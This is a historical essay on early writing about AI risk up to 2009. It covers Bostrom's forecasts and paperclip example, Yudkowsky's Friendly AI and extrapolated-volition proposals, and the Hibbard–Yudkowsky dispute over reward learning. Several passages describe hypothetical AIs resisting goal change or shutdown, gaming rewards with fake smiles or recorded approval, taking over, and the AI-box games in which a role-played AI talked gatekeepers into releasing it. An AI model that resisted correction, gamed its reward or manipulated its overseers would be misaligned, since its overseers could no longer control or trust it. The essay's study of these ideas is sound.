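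The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked similar questions in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (Harvard University Press, 2007). His main cases were terrorism, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. No chapter is about AI.

Jason Matheny's "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" (2007) appeared in *Risk Analysis*, a peer-reviewed journal well suited to the subject. The ten-page paper mentions AI in only part of one sentence. After nearer dangers such as nuclear war, asteroids and engineered microbes, Matheny listed technologies that were still theoretical, including self-improving computers that might be ingenious enough to create uniquely powerful weapons.

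Matheny used asteroids for his worked example. He supposed that a $20 billion defence would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction by asteroid this century, and that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, with 10 billion people alive at any time. That future contains 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of human life, so halving the risk would save an expected 8 billion years of life at $2.50 each.

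The same method would make research on AI risk look highly cost-effective. A $10 million programme that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 16 million expected years of life, at about 60 cents each. But while astronomers can use craters and surveys of the sky to estimate how often asteroids strike, the one in a billion is made up, and with so many future lives at stake, almost any made-up number would justify the expense.

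### Bostrom's forecasts

Bostrom wrote about AI repeatedly in these years, and at first he was mainly interested in when it would arrive. In his 1997 essay, written at the London School of Economics, he proposed that philosophers take up prediction. Superhuman AI was only one of several things he thought advanced nanotechnology would make possible. The essay later appeared in *Coloquia Manilana*, a journal that few AI researchers are likely to have read.

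Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. The *International Journal of Futures Studies* published it, and a philosophy journal reprinted it in 2006. He estimated the processing power of the brain by multiplying four numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

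Bostrom rounded his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁷ operations per second and treated it as an upper limit. Moravec had reached a lower figure, 10¹⁴, by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges in an image. The fastest computer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. The software would depend on neuroscientists learning the basic principles of the brain, which Bostrom thought might take fifteen years, though he called this "a wild guess".

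The hardware forecast did well. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom reported that an IBM machine had passed Moravec's figure, though general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. In March 2008 he explained that he had only meant to outline the case in favour, and put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent.

Bostrom discussed danger in one paragraph of the paper and two sentences of its conclusion. He called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that superintelligent machines would not harm people. If they could not, he thought somebody would probably build the machines anyway, for profit, out of curiosity, or because they did not mind machines gradually displacing humans.

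Bostrom's next paper on the subject, *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), appeared in 2003 in *Futures*, an established and better-known academic journal, along with a symposium on it. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom replied to five commentators and restated his claims that machines had a substantial chance of outsmarting humans within 50 years, that the effects would be immense, and that people should therefore give the prospect serious attention. None of these three claims is about danger, and the 2012 bibliography does not count the article among its journal papers on AI risk. The article's publication does show that an academic journal would publish a debate about superhuman machines.

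### AI in the classification of existential risks

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four groups with names adapted from a poem by T. S. Eliot. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

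He listed eleven bangs in rough order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. Engineered diseases came fifth and asteroids tenth.

He gave superintelligence fewer than 100 words, most of them on the example of the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. In that example, the designers mistakenly make a means, more computing power, the machine's highest goal. He did not explain why he ranked this danger fourth, and he described the order as a basis for discussion. He gave nanotechnology much more attention, and used it as his example when he asked whether states might ever have to use force against a country that refused to regulate a dangerous technology.

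Bostrom also lists AI among the shrieks. A flawed superintelligence might take over and carry out its faulty goals without causing extinction, or a small group might control the first superintelligence and impose its own values on everyone. But he thought it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human intelligence would exterminate people in a conventional war, a story he called common in the mass media.

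In an appendix he outlined how machines could do harm without any programming mistake. He published the full argument in 2004, in a chapter on the future of human evolution in an edited collection. Machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so competition among them could change their population very quickly. Those that spend resources on anything unproductive, such as play, will grow more slowly than those that only work. Suppose two populations start at equal size, and the workers double each year while the others multiply by 1.9. The others will make up about 7 per cent of the total after 50 years and less than 1 per cent after 100. The survivors might be very efficient but have no experiences that people would consider worthwhile.

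Bostrom thought that only coordination at the highest level could reliably prevent this, perhaps through a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He also listed superintelligence as a danger in the same paper.

### Paperclips and the choice of a first goal

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) dealt only with AI. It fills six pages of a conference volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics, which was not a leading venue in either AI or philosophy. Bostrom called the paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, and one of them, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips, became the best-known example in the subject.

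Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could have any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers might give it such a goal by mistake. It would then turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal. Limiting the number of paperclips might not help. Burden and colleagues describe a later version in which the machine must make exactly one million and then stop. Because it can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting them again.

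Bostrom thought the choice of the first goal was so important because he expected the goal to last. Like Omohundro four years later, he argued that a machine would judge any change of goal by the goal it already had. A machine built to make paperclips would therefore keep that goal, and so would a machine built to be friendly. Bostrom limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, which people often lack. He recommended building machines with such a goal so that their friendliness would be stable. However, if programmers got the goal slightly wrong, the machine would keep the mistake for the same reason.

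He suggested that designers might not need to spell out the goal in full. They could ask the machine to work out what they would have wanted if they had been more intelligent and had thought about it for a very long time. This might avoid the problem of a badly worded request, but only if the machine already had the goal of answering honestly and acting on the answer. He also warned of a "false utopia", a future that people might approve of in advance but that would turn out to have lost something essential to human life.

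Bostrom nevertheless wanted superintelligence soon, because it could help with other dangers. Suppose that superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology each have a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent.

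These figures are invented, and the conclusion assumes that rushing does not make superintelligence more dangerous. If rushing raised that risk from 20 to 40 per cent, waiting would be safer. Bostrom recommended building it "with great care, as soon as possible", but did not say whether care or speed should take priority if they conflicted.

### Yudkowsky's chapter

Yudkowsky completed a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* on 31 August 2006. Oxford University Press published it in 2008 as "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". At 38 pages, the chapter gave AI far more space than any earlier general work on catastrophe.

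Yudkowsky said he had to argue from his own perspective because there was "virtually no discussion" of the subject in the technical literature. As of January 2006, he knew of no major works to cite. He was nearly right about technical papers but less so about books. Bill Hibbard had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, and Yudkowsky thanked him for comments on the draft.

Yudkowsky began with the tendency to imagine AI as human. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because human brains share a design, which evolution more or less guarantees. If an organ needed ten genes, and each was present in a random half of the population, only one person in 1,024 would have a working organ. Complex organs can therefore evolve only from genes that nearly everybody has. An AI need not share the human design, but people picture it that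 way even when they know better. In an experiment he cited, people heard stories about Uncomp, a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. They still thought of it in strongly human terms, although less so than people who heard the same stories about God.

Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a huge map on which humanity is a tiny circle in one corner. Two AIs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. A program of a trillion bits can take 2 to the power of a trillion forms, so a claim about all such minds has that many chances of being false. This counts equally against assuming that superintelligent machines will be kind and assuming that they will hate people. It also means that Omohundro's claim that almost any powerful AI would resist being turned off needs strong support. He could not support it by appealing to what a person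 would do, so he had to argue from the logic of pursuing goals.

Yudkowsky argued that people also confuse what a machine could do with what it would try to do. His joke example was someone who reasons that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them. But a machine could kill people without hating them, he wrote, because they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He thought people underestimated its power to do so because the word "intelligence" made them think of a clever professor rather than of what separates humans from mice. To those who said that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replied that intelligent beings invented guns.

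Yudkowsky then distinguished two ways to fail at building a friendly machine. A philosophical failure happens when the designers aim at the wrong thing, so that people would be worse off even if the machine worked perfectly. He gave the example of programmers who build an AI to bring about communism because they sincerely believe it will make people happy. A technical failure happens when the machine does not do what its designers think it does. He illustrated this with a well-known story about army researchers who trained a neural network to recognise photographs of camouflaged tanks. It did well on photographs kept back for testing, but failed when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

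The tank story may be a legend, but learning programs do make the mistake it describes. Of Bostrom's examples, the paperclip maker is a technical failure, because nobody wanted it, and the false utopia is a philosophical one. Better programming could prevent the paperclip maker but would only produce the false utopia more reliably.

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, to explain why an AI might improve suddenly. As long as each splitting atom caused fewer than one further atom to split, on average, the reaction died out. Just above one, it kept growing. Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI makes possible. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to a total of

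1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

At k = 0.9994 the total is about 1,667 improvements, and then progress stops. At k = 1.0006 there is no limit.

This explains the step missing from Good's argument more clearly than Good or Vinge had, and it shows how slow progress could become fast without much warning. But we can't infer the value of k for a real AI from the reactor. The formula also includes the number of improvements but not their size, so it does not answer the objection to Good that the gains might shrink. Yudkowsky thought designers should prepare for a sudden jump because they could not rule one out and would not be able to correct a machine that had surpassed them. He did not claim to have proved that a jump would happen.

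Speed mattered especially if the jump was local, with one project's machine pulling far ahead of the others. That machine's goals could then decide the outcome for everyone. A safety plan that required every laboratory to cooperate would then fail if one refused, but a single careful project could protect everyone by making the jump first. If many projects instead advanced slowly and together, people would have time to notice a dangerous machine, and other machines might be able to restrain it.

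### What readers made of it

Peter McCluskey reviewed the volume on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in September 2008. He called the AI chapter probably the most important in the book, since few of the people trying to build AI seemed to understand the possibilities it described. He found some of its claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible, but he thought this hardly weakened the argument, which required only an important first-mover advantage that depended little on speed.

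McCluskey was right that a lead can be valuable without a takeover in a few days, but speed matters more than he allowed, because the lead has to last until the machine becomes dominant. If one project is six months ahead and its machine takes a week to do so, its rivals have no chance to respond. If the machine takes ten years, they will catch up long before then, unless it can use its early advantage to hold them back.

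The economist Robin Hanson disagreed more fundamentally. He doubted that one project could get so far ahead, and expected many projects to share their gains by trading with and copying one another. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the exchange as a book. The chapter's most debatable claim received close criticism soon after publication, but outside the academic journals.

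These early critics also already knew the subject. Yudkowsky had thanked both McCluskey and Hanson for comments on his draft, and Bostrom had thanked both for help with his 1998 paper. Baum's review in the journal *Risk Analysis* covered the whole volume in two pages. Philosophers did eventually cite the AI chapter. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 35 works that do, including Chalmers's 2010 article on the singularity.

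By then AI was recognised as a global risk, but it did not yet have its own research literature. Other contributors to *Global Catastrophic Risks* could summarise decades of work on volcanoes or epidemics, while Yudkowsky had to introduce his subject and also argue for his own conclusions. The same gap is visible in Bostrom's references. For further analysis of badly programmed superintelligence, his 2002 paper refers readers to a document on Friendly AI that Yudkowsky had put on the Singularity Institute's website. His 2003 paper cites a later version of that document, along with a web page about an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement.

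## Writing outside academic venues, 1991 to 2008

Bostrom referred his readers to the Singularity Institute's website for a fuller account. The website was one of several places online where people discussed dangerous AI at length. The longest texts on the subject from before 2008 appeared there, and readers argued about them mostly by email.

### Lists, websites and a blog

The Extropians mailing list started in 1991. Extropians hoped technology would let people live far longer and become far more intelligent. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, members first proposed many ideas there that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed in public. Yudkowsky's own list, SL4, dealt more narrowly with superhuman AI and its consequences. Its name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he devised for how startling people find ideas about future technology.

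SIAI, which Yudkowsky had founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins, published its texts on its own website. Until 2006 its official purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Goertzel published his essays in the online journal he ran. In November 2006 Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky posted essays that later helped start LessWrong.

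Many of the same people used several of these places. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) asked SL4, the Extropians' chat list and half a dozen other groups for corrections to his chapters for the Oxford volume.

Yudkowsky also recruited people from this circle for the confinement experiment that Bostrom cited. He played the AI and could communicate only by text, while a volunteer played the gatekeeper. The timeline lists three games, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper released the AI each time. This was some evidence against the common assumption that people could simply refuse to let a dangerous machine out. But Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so outsiders could not examine how he had persuaded the gatekeepers.

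### *Creating Friendly AI*

Early in 2001 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of a long document on Friendly AI, and the Singularity Institute invited comments from "the academic and futurist communities". That May, Kurzweil's website published a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), with a reference to the longer text. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed on 15 June. It is nearly 280 pages long, including a 46-page glossary, and opens with praise from Goertzel and from Eric Drexler, the best-known writer on nanotechnology.

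Yudkowsky was concerned with any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world, no matter how much more advanced it became. He therefore ruled out safety measures that depended on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, because they would fail as it improved. He also thought designers should assume they could not restrain it by force. That left the machine's goals as the only reliable source of safety.

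He did not want programmers to list the right action for every situation. In one of his examples, the people of an imaginary planet fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, but both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would need to know what both parties were trying to achieve and then find out which side was safer, so programmers would not have to tell it which side to choose.

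The design extended this idea to the machine's own goals, in roughly four steps.

1. Programmers give the AI a first description of its goal, and it treats the description as an approximation of what they meant.
2. It treats their later statements as evidence about what they meant, so it has a reason to accept corrections.
3. It studies the process that created it. If it finds that part of its goal came from a typing error, for example, it can discard that part.
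4. Eventually it understands people well enough to separate what nearly all of them share from what is peculiar to individuals, including its programmers, and bases its idea of friendliness on the shared part.

The second step was a possible answer to the resistance to new goals that Omohundro and Bostrom would also describe, because a machine that treats its goal as a guess can accept better information about that goal. But programmers must still define "what they meant" in terms the machine can use. If they get that definition wrong, the machine will revise its goal towards the wrong one.

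In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) pointed out that SIAI's recommendations depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. He also noted that the machine would need to be superintelligent before it could carry out the fourth step, and that SIAI had not specified which values should guide the machine's learning until then.

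Yudkowsky (2003) replied by email the next day and agreed that the theory was "confessedly incomplete". He said a working version would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI, and computations the AI knew how to perform. It would also have to specify how to teach the AI. He thought a young Friendly AI should not act in the real world at all until such a version existed.

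By June 2006 Yudkowsky had abandoned the document. His assessment of it is recorded in an email in which Hibbard (2006) answered him point by point. Yudkowsky could not think offhand of any positive proposal in the document that he would still call correct, except perhaps a derivation of a standard result about the value of information. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods, and asked people to redirect their links to his new chapter.

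### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

Yudkowsky's next proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), divided Friendly AI into three tasks: keeping a goal stable while the machine rewrites itself, choosing something good for it to do, and designing a framework in which the chosen goal would not automatically wipe out humanity. The 37-page essay deals only with the second task, although he thought the third was the hardest.

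He started with the difference between what someone asks for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and proposed that a superintelligent machine work out the volition of humanity as a whole. It would go through these steps:

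1. Work out what each person would want if they knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
2. Work out what they would want if they had longer to think, or could think better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week.
3. Allow for the kind of person they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely hopes to become someone who does not hate. Killing Steve is then not part of Fred's volition.
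4. Allow for how people would influence one another as they matured, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
5. Find the wishes that agree. This is not a simple majority vote, and a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent.
6. Act on those wishes, but require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.
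7. Ask whether people would want a different procedure altogether, and if so, replace this one.

The sixth step protects people from wishes that they can't understand. Suppose the machine calculates that humanity's distant, much wiser selves would probably value cheesecake enormously. That would justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but not filling everyone's life with cheesecake now. If the machine cannot predict what people want, or if their wishes conflict too much, it should leave the question open, ask a programmer, or shut down.

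The final step is the most important, because Yudkowsky did not expect the first procedure to last. He thought other writers' lists of moral principles for machines provided no way to correct the writers' mistakes. If human motives have hundreds of parts and a designer copies only ten, the machine will ignore the rest. It might, for example, protect people from harm by taking away their liberty.

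He also wanted to avoid giving his own opinions special weight. He asked himself what he would advise al-Qaeda's programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake. He would advise them not to write their present beliefs into it, and he decided to follow the same advice.

The essay leaves several serious problems open, most of which Yudkowsky pointed out himself. He did not say how to build such a machine or how it would read anyone's volition. People's wishes might not agree even after all this reflection, in which case he would allow programmers to try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, up to about three attempts in all. Choosing among three outcomes would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), and he thought anyone who needed many more tries was incompetent.

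Most people might also turn out to be selfish. If 80 per cent would, on reflection, vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, the procedure might let them. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggested that the programmers might instead appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

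The Last Judge only partly solves the problem. Yudkowsky observed that much of life in 2000, including marriages between black and white people, would have horrified even many American abolitionists of 1800. A judge from the present might veto a good future for similar reasons, or approve a bad one that looked familiar. He also did not know whether a machine could predict people accurately enough without creating conscious simulations, and told the reader who raised the question to ask again in a year.

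Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of the proposal before it appeared. In the fifth and sixth steps, he had made the rules about how much agreement the machine needed part of its starting design. Within two days he decided that they might make the design too hard to change, because if changing the rules requires a compromise, people can hardly ever agree to stop requiring compromises. He now considered the rules optional additions for a society that had chosen to live under the procedure. He left the original passage in, added the correction, and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

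In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard considered the theory an improvement on SIAI's earlier work but doubted that human wishes would ever converge. Yudkowsky had planned for the system to shut down safely if they did not. Hibbard replied that a shutdown would not stop others from building a superintelligent machine by another method. This is a strong objection because Yudkowsky himself believed that careless projects were likely to appear and that a failed one could kill everyone.

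Hibbard's mathematical objection is weaker. SIAI hoped to prove that a machine's main goal would never change, and Hibbard thought this conflicted with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, but it does not follow that the statement that a particular machine's goal will never change is one of them.

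### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving machines an emotion that he called unconditional love for all humans, rather than restricting them with laws like Asimov's. He published the proposal in 2001 in the newsletter of a computer graphics society, and the academic press Kluwer published his book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002.

His method used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to do what earns more of it. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more powerful machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were not. These machines would also learn to predict people's future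 happiness and include the predictions in their values.

Yudkowsky objected that a machine could earn this reward without making anyone happy in the ordinary sense. In a May 2003 exchange preserved by Hibbard (2003), he suggested that it might give everyone a drug or replace them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The plan would appear to work until the machine became powerful enough to do either.

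Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would develop a much richer idea of happiness than a fixed response to a smile. He gave the example of a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later connects these with everything it learns about her. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

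The comparison assumes that the machine will develop as a person does. A baby has a human brain, and Hibbard's affection did not depend only on a sound. A machine rewarded only for the sound might learn everything about human life and use that knowledge to produce more of the sound.

In the draft of his chapter for the Oxford volume, Yudkowsky changed the mannequins to microscopic smiley faces covering the galaxy. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory. He wrote that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face, and that even simple neural networks could learn to do so.

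Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could detect the difference, but he did not think the difference would necessarily affect its goals. In his illustration, a programmer trains the machine on 15 labelled examples, and it later labels 18 new things. The table shows the labels it would give them under two different rules.

| Data | Rule 1: a smiling person | Rule 2: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|
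| Training: 3 human smiles | Yes | Yes |
| Training: 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars | No | No |
| Later: 2 human smiles | Yes | Yes |
| Later: 3 tiny smiley faces | No | Yes |
| Later: 13 other things, including galaxies | No | No |

Both rules fit the training examples, so the programmer cannot tell which one the machine has learned. A cleverer machine would apply its rule more accurately, but the 18 new things would not make it switch from the second rule to the first. Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a later blog post, *Magical Categories*. In the discussion there, he pointed out that an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource. A machine cannot work out which of these categories its trainer had in mind just by understanding apples very well.

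Hibbard had meanwhile changed his proposal. In a 2004 symposium paper, he suggested that machines keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and be rewarded for agreeing with human judgements. He thought that people agreed overwhelmingly about what counts as a human being, and that a machine trained this way would therefore not mistake a smiley face for one. Yudkowsky saw the same flaw in the new proposal, because the machine could build tiny loudspeakers that played "Yes! Good job!" and count them as human agreement.

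Continued training would help if mistakes appeared while people could still correct them. But Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that a young machine cannot cover the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody will have a chance to teach it that this is wrong. By the time it can, people's disapproval will come too late to correct it. The argument is much stronger if machines become powerful suddenly. If they improve slowly, some will probably make smaller mistakes of this kind first, and their makers can learn from those mistakes.

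Goertzel had made a similar point three years earlier. In a message quoted by Hibbard (2003), he wrote that the key division in the debate was between people who expected a "hard takeoff", in which one AI system might improve itself very rapidly, and those who expected a gradual approach. Hibbard and Yudkowsky's argument about smiles could not settle that disagreement.

Yudkowsky won the narrower argument. Hibbard's charge of contradiction depended on confusing a machine's ability to distinguish two things with which of them it will value, and the first does not determine the second. But Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky had not shown that every form of reinforcement learning must fail. He also noticed that SIAI's own plan relied on a machine that could recognise people and respond when they screamed, so Yudkowsky too would have to teach a machine what counted as a person.

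### Correction without referees

The exchange improved both men's positions a little. Hibbard withdrew his claim that engineers should build in a permanent way of recognising human emotions, and accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize". Yudkowsky offered to note in a footnote that Hibbard's ideas had changed, and to link to his reply.

But he would not remove the 2001 quotation. He thought the newer paper had the same problem but no paragraph that explained it as clearly to outsiders. Hibbard considered this unfair, and there was no referee to decide between them.

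Yudkowsky chose Hibbard as his example of a mistake he thought many AI researchers made because Hibbard had put his ideas into print. The book's editors had asked Yudkowsky to quote particular people who held the views he was criticising. Most of them had expressed those views in conversation or in emails, and he didn't think it fair to judge a quick email by the standards of a published paper. He had searched Hibbard's articles specifically for a journal citation, but the publication he described as "a peer-reviewed AI journal" was the graphics newsletter.

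They also disagreed about politics, which took up much of Hibbard's 2003 critique. Hibbard expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful machines and to design them for profit or military power. He wanted a public movement to press for regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development. Yudkowsky thought the main danger was accidental. In his view, anyone careless enough to build a machine for a selfish purpose would probably fail to control it, so people who fought over its values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

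When Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would help, Hibbard (2003) replied that unregulated AI was very likely to be unsafe, and he later posted a draft regulation. Hibbard had good reason to distrust a plan that relied on the good intentions of whoever succeeded first. He mentioned the computer scientist George Davida, who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977 and was threatened with prison by the American government if he published his work. But regulators would have needed to know which designs were safe, and neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard could tell them.

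### Goertzel, Legg, de Garis and Kurzweil

Goertzel took a less exact approach to friendliness. In his 2004 essay "Encouraging a Positive Transcension", he suggested that advanced AI should be guided by broad values such as joy, growth and choice. Such broad values leave room for moral progress and for minds that are not human, but they are also so open to interpretation that a machine might satisfy them by producing plenty of joy and growth in a world with no people. Goertzel was building AI himself and expected to learn much of what he needed to know about machine ethics from working with early systems.

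Shane Legg, then a doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote a blog post in 2006 called "Friendly AI is bunk". Goertzel later cited Legg's writing from that year in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, when he argued that friendliness is harder to define formally than it seems. A proof that a machine will remain friendly requires a mathematical definition of friendliness, which Yudkowsky had admitted in 2003 that he did not have. But this is an argument against guarantees, and a design could make a machine much safer even if nobody could prove it perfectly safe.

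Two books published in 2005 reached people who did not follow the mailing lists. One was *The Artilect War* by Hugo de Garis, a researcher who worked on artificial brains. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", was his word for a godlike machine. He expected humanity to split between Cosmists, who want to build such machines, and Terrans, who think them too dangerous, and he forecast a war between them with weapons powerful enough to kill billions. The catastrophe could therefore happen before anyone had built a superintelligent machine. De Garis had little evidence that people would divide so sharply, or that they would fight a world war instead of negotiating.

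Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* has a chapter on the promise and peril of the three technologies Joy had feared. Kurzweil was more worried here than his reputation suggests. He thought people could develop defences against engineered viruses and self-copying nanomachines, but did not believe any purely technical measure would contain a hostile machine more intelligent than its makers. He hoped advanced AI would grow out of human society and adopt its values, and recommended strengthening tolerance and liberty in the meantime. He did not explain how AI would acquire those values, the question Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing about.

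### What informal publication gained and lost

Informal publication was fast. Hibbard posted his first critique on 9 May 2003, and Yudkowsky's detailed answer is dated 12:14 a.m. on 10 May, but the chapter Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 did not appear until 2008. Authors could also write at any length. No journal would have printed all of *Creating Friendly AI*, and in his 2006 emails Yudkowsky complained that he had no room in the Oxford chapter to discuss anything in detail.

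Disputes were public, and anyone on the SL4 mailing list could join in. The essay on extrapolated volition ends with ten questions, several of them credited to named readers. One reader worried that the proposal would let a majority coerce a minority, and Yudkowsky printed the exchange although he did not fully answer the objection. But he also ran the list and could set its rules. He announced that anyone who wanted to speculate there about what the proposed AI would decide must first donate to SIAI, at $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month or $1,000 for a permanent pass. A journal editor could hardly have charged readers to discuss his own theory. Yudkowsky wanted to discourage idle speculation, and people could still point out problems for free.

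Referees might have made both authors define their terms sooner, even if they did not settle the argument about smiling faces. A referee would probably have asked Hibbard to specify his reward as an algorithm, and SIAI to define the words he had criticised it for leaving vague. Without referees, critics had to find such gaps after publication, and authors could ignore them.

Readers also had trouble telling which texts were current. After 2006, someone who followed Bostrom's references to SIAI's work would find ideas that their author no longer held. Later writers lost track of the arguments. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* dates the start of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hibbard to 2006, but it began in 2003. Much of the correspondence survives because Hibbard kept copies on his university web page. Within a few years of Legg's post, readers were reporting a dead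 link to it.

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser wrote that members of the Extropians list had agreed to keep their discussions from before 1998 private. Publishing them would require permission from everyone involved, which he considered nearly impossible to get. He had collected all the later posts he could find and put them online.

Wei Dai, a programmer who had taken part in these discussions for years, made another copy of the archive because the original site blocked search engines. He found that the archive also contained posts from 1996 and 1997, and asked why Muehlhauser had said these were private. Muehlhauser replied that he had "probably got the year wrong". They did not establish when the private period ended, or whether the posts from those two years were complete.

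On either account, the public archive leaves out roughly the list's first five years. Those years include the period around Vinge's 1993 essay, when some of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later made famous may have first appeared. Former members may remember who proposed what, but other people cannot check those memories without the posts. Historians also cannot tell whether the early Extropians discussed AI as a catastrophe or mainly looked forward to it.

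## Workshops and conferences, 1993 to 2009

The mailing-list archives have gaps, but most meetings left programmes and lists of speakers. These show which writers on AI risk had a chance to meet, and when university AI researchers began to attend. Published papers are a poor guide to both, because authors often did not cite people they knew.

### A NASA symposium on distant technology

Vinge presented his 1993 essay at a symposium held on 30 and 31 March at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the proceedings, lists NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute as sponsors. A volunteer group of scientists and engineers at Lewis organised the symposium to discuss technologies that did not exist yet. They invited four keynote speakers who had each worked in two fields: Vinge, Moravec, a specialist in exploring Mars by remote control, and a specialist in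 virtual reality.

Vinge's essay takes up about 12 of the volume's roughly 280 pages. The other papers cover subjects such as robot vision, rocket engines and a plan to colonise the Milky Way, and judging by their titles, none is mainly about danger.

J. Storrs Hall presented a poster at the symposium, which Vinge and Moravec also attended. Hall published his paper on self-improving AI 14 years later. The programme cannot show whether the three discussed that subject, although the organisers chose a poster session so that people could question the presenters.

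The organisers thought new ideas needed "a less rigorous environment" than established projects. In their own in-house discussions, they used a feedback sheet on which listeners wrote what was positive and interesting about an idea before writing what was wrong with it. That was a reasonable way to get engineers to speculate, but NASA's name on the cover does not mean AI specialists had checked Vinge's forecast.

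### Two meetings in May 2006, and a second Summit

The Singularity Institute and partners at Stanford University held the first Singularity Summit there on 13 May 2006. Speakers included Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. Danger was one of several themes, since many speakers hoped for a singularity.

Three days before the Singularity Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He thought the obvious choice was James Hughes, a bioethicist who headed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and was puzzled that the organisers had left Hughes out.

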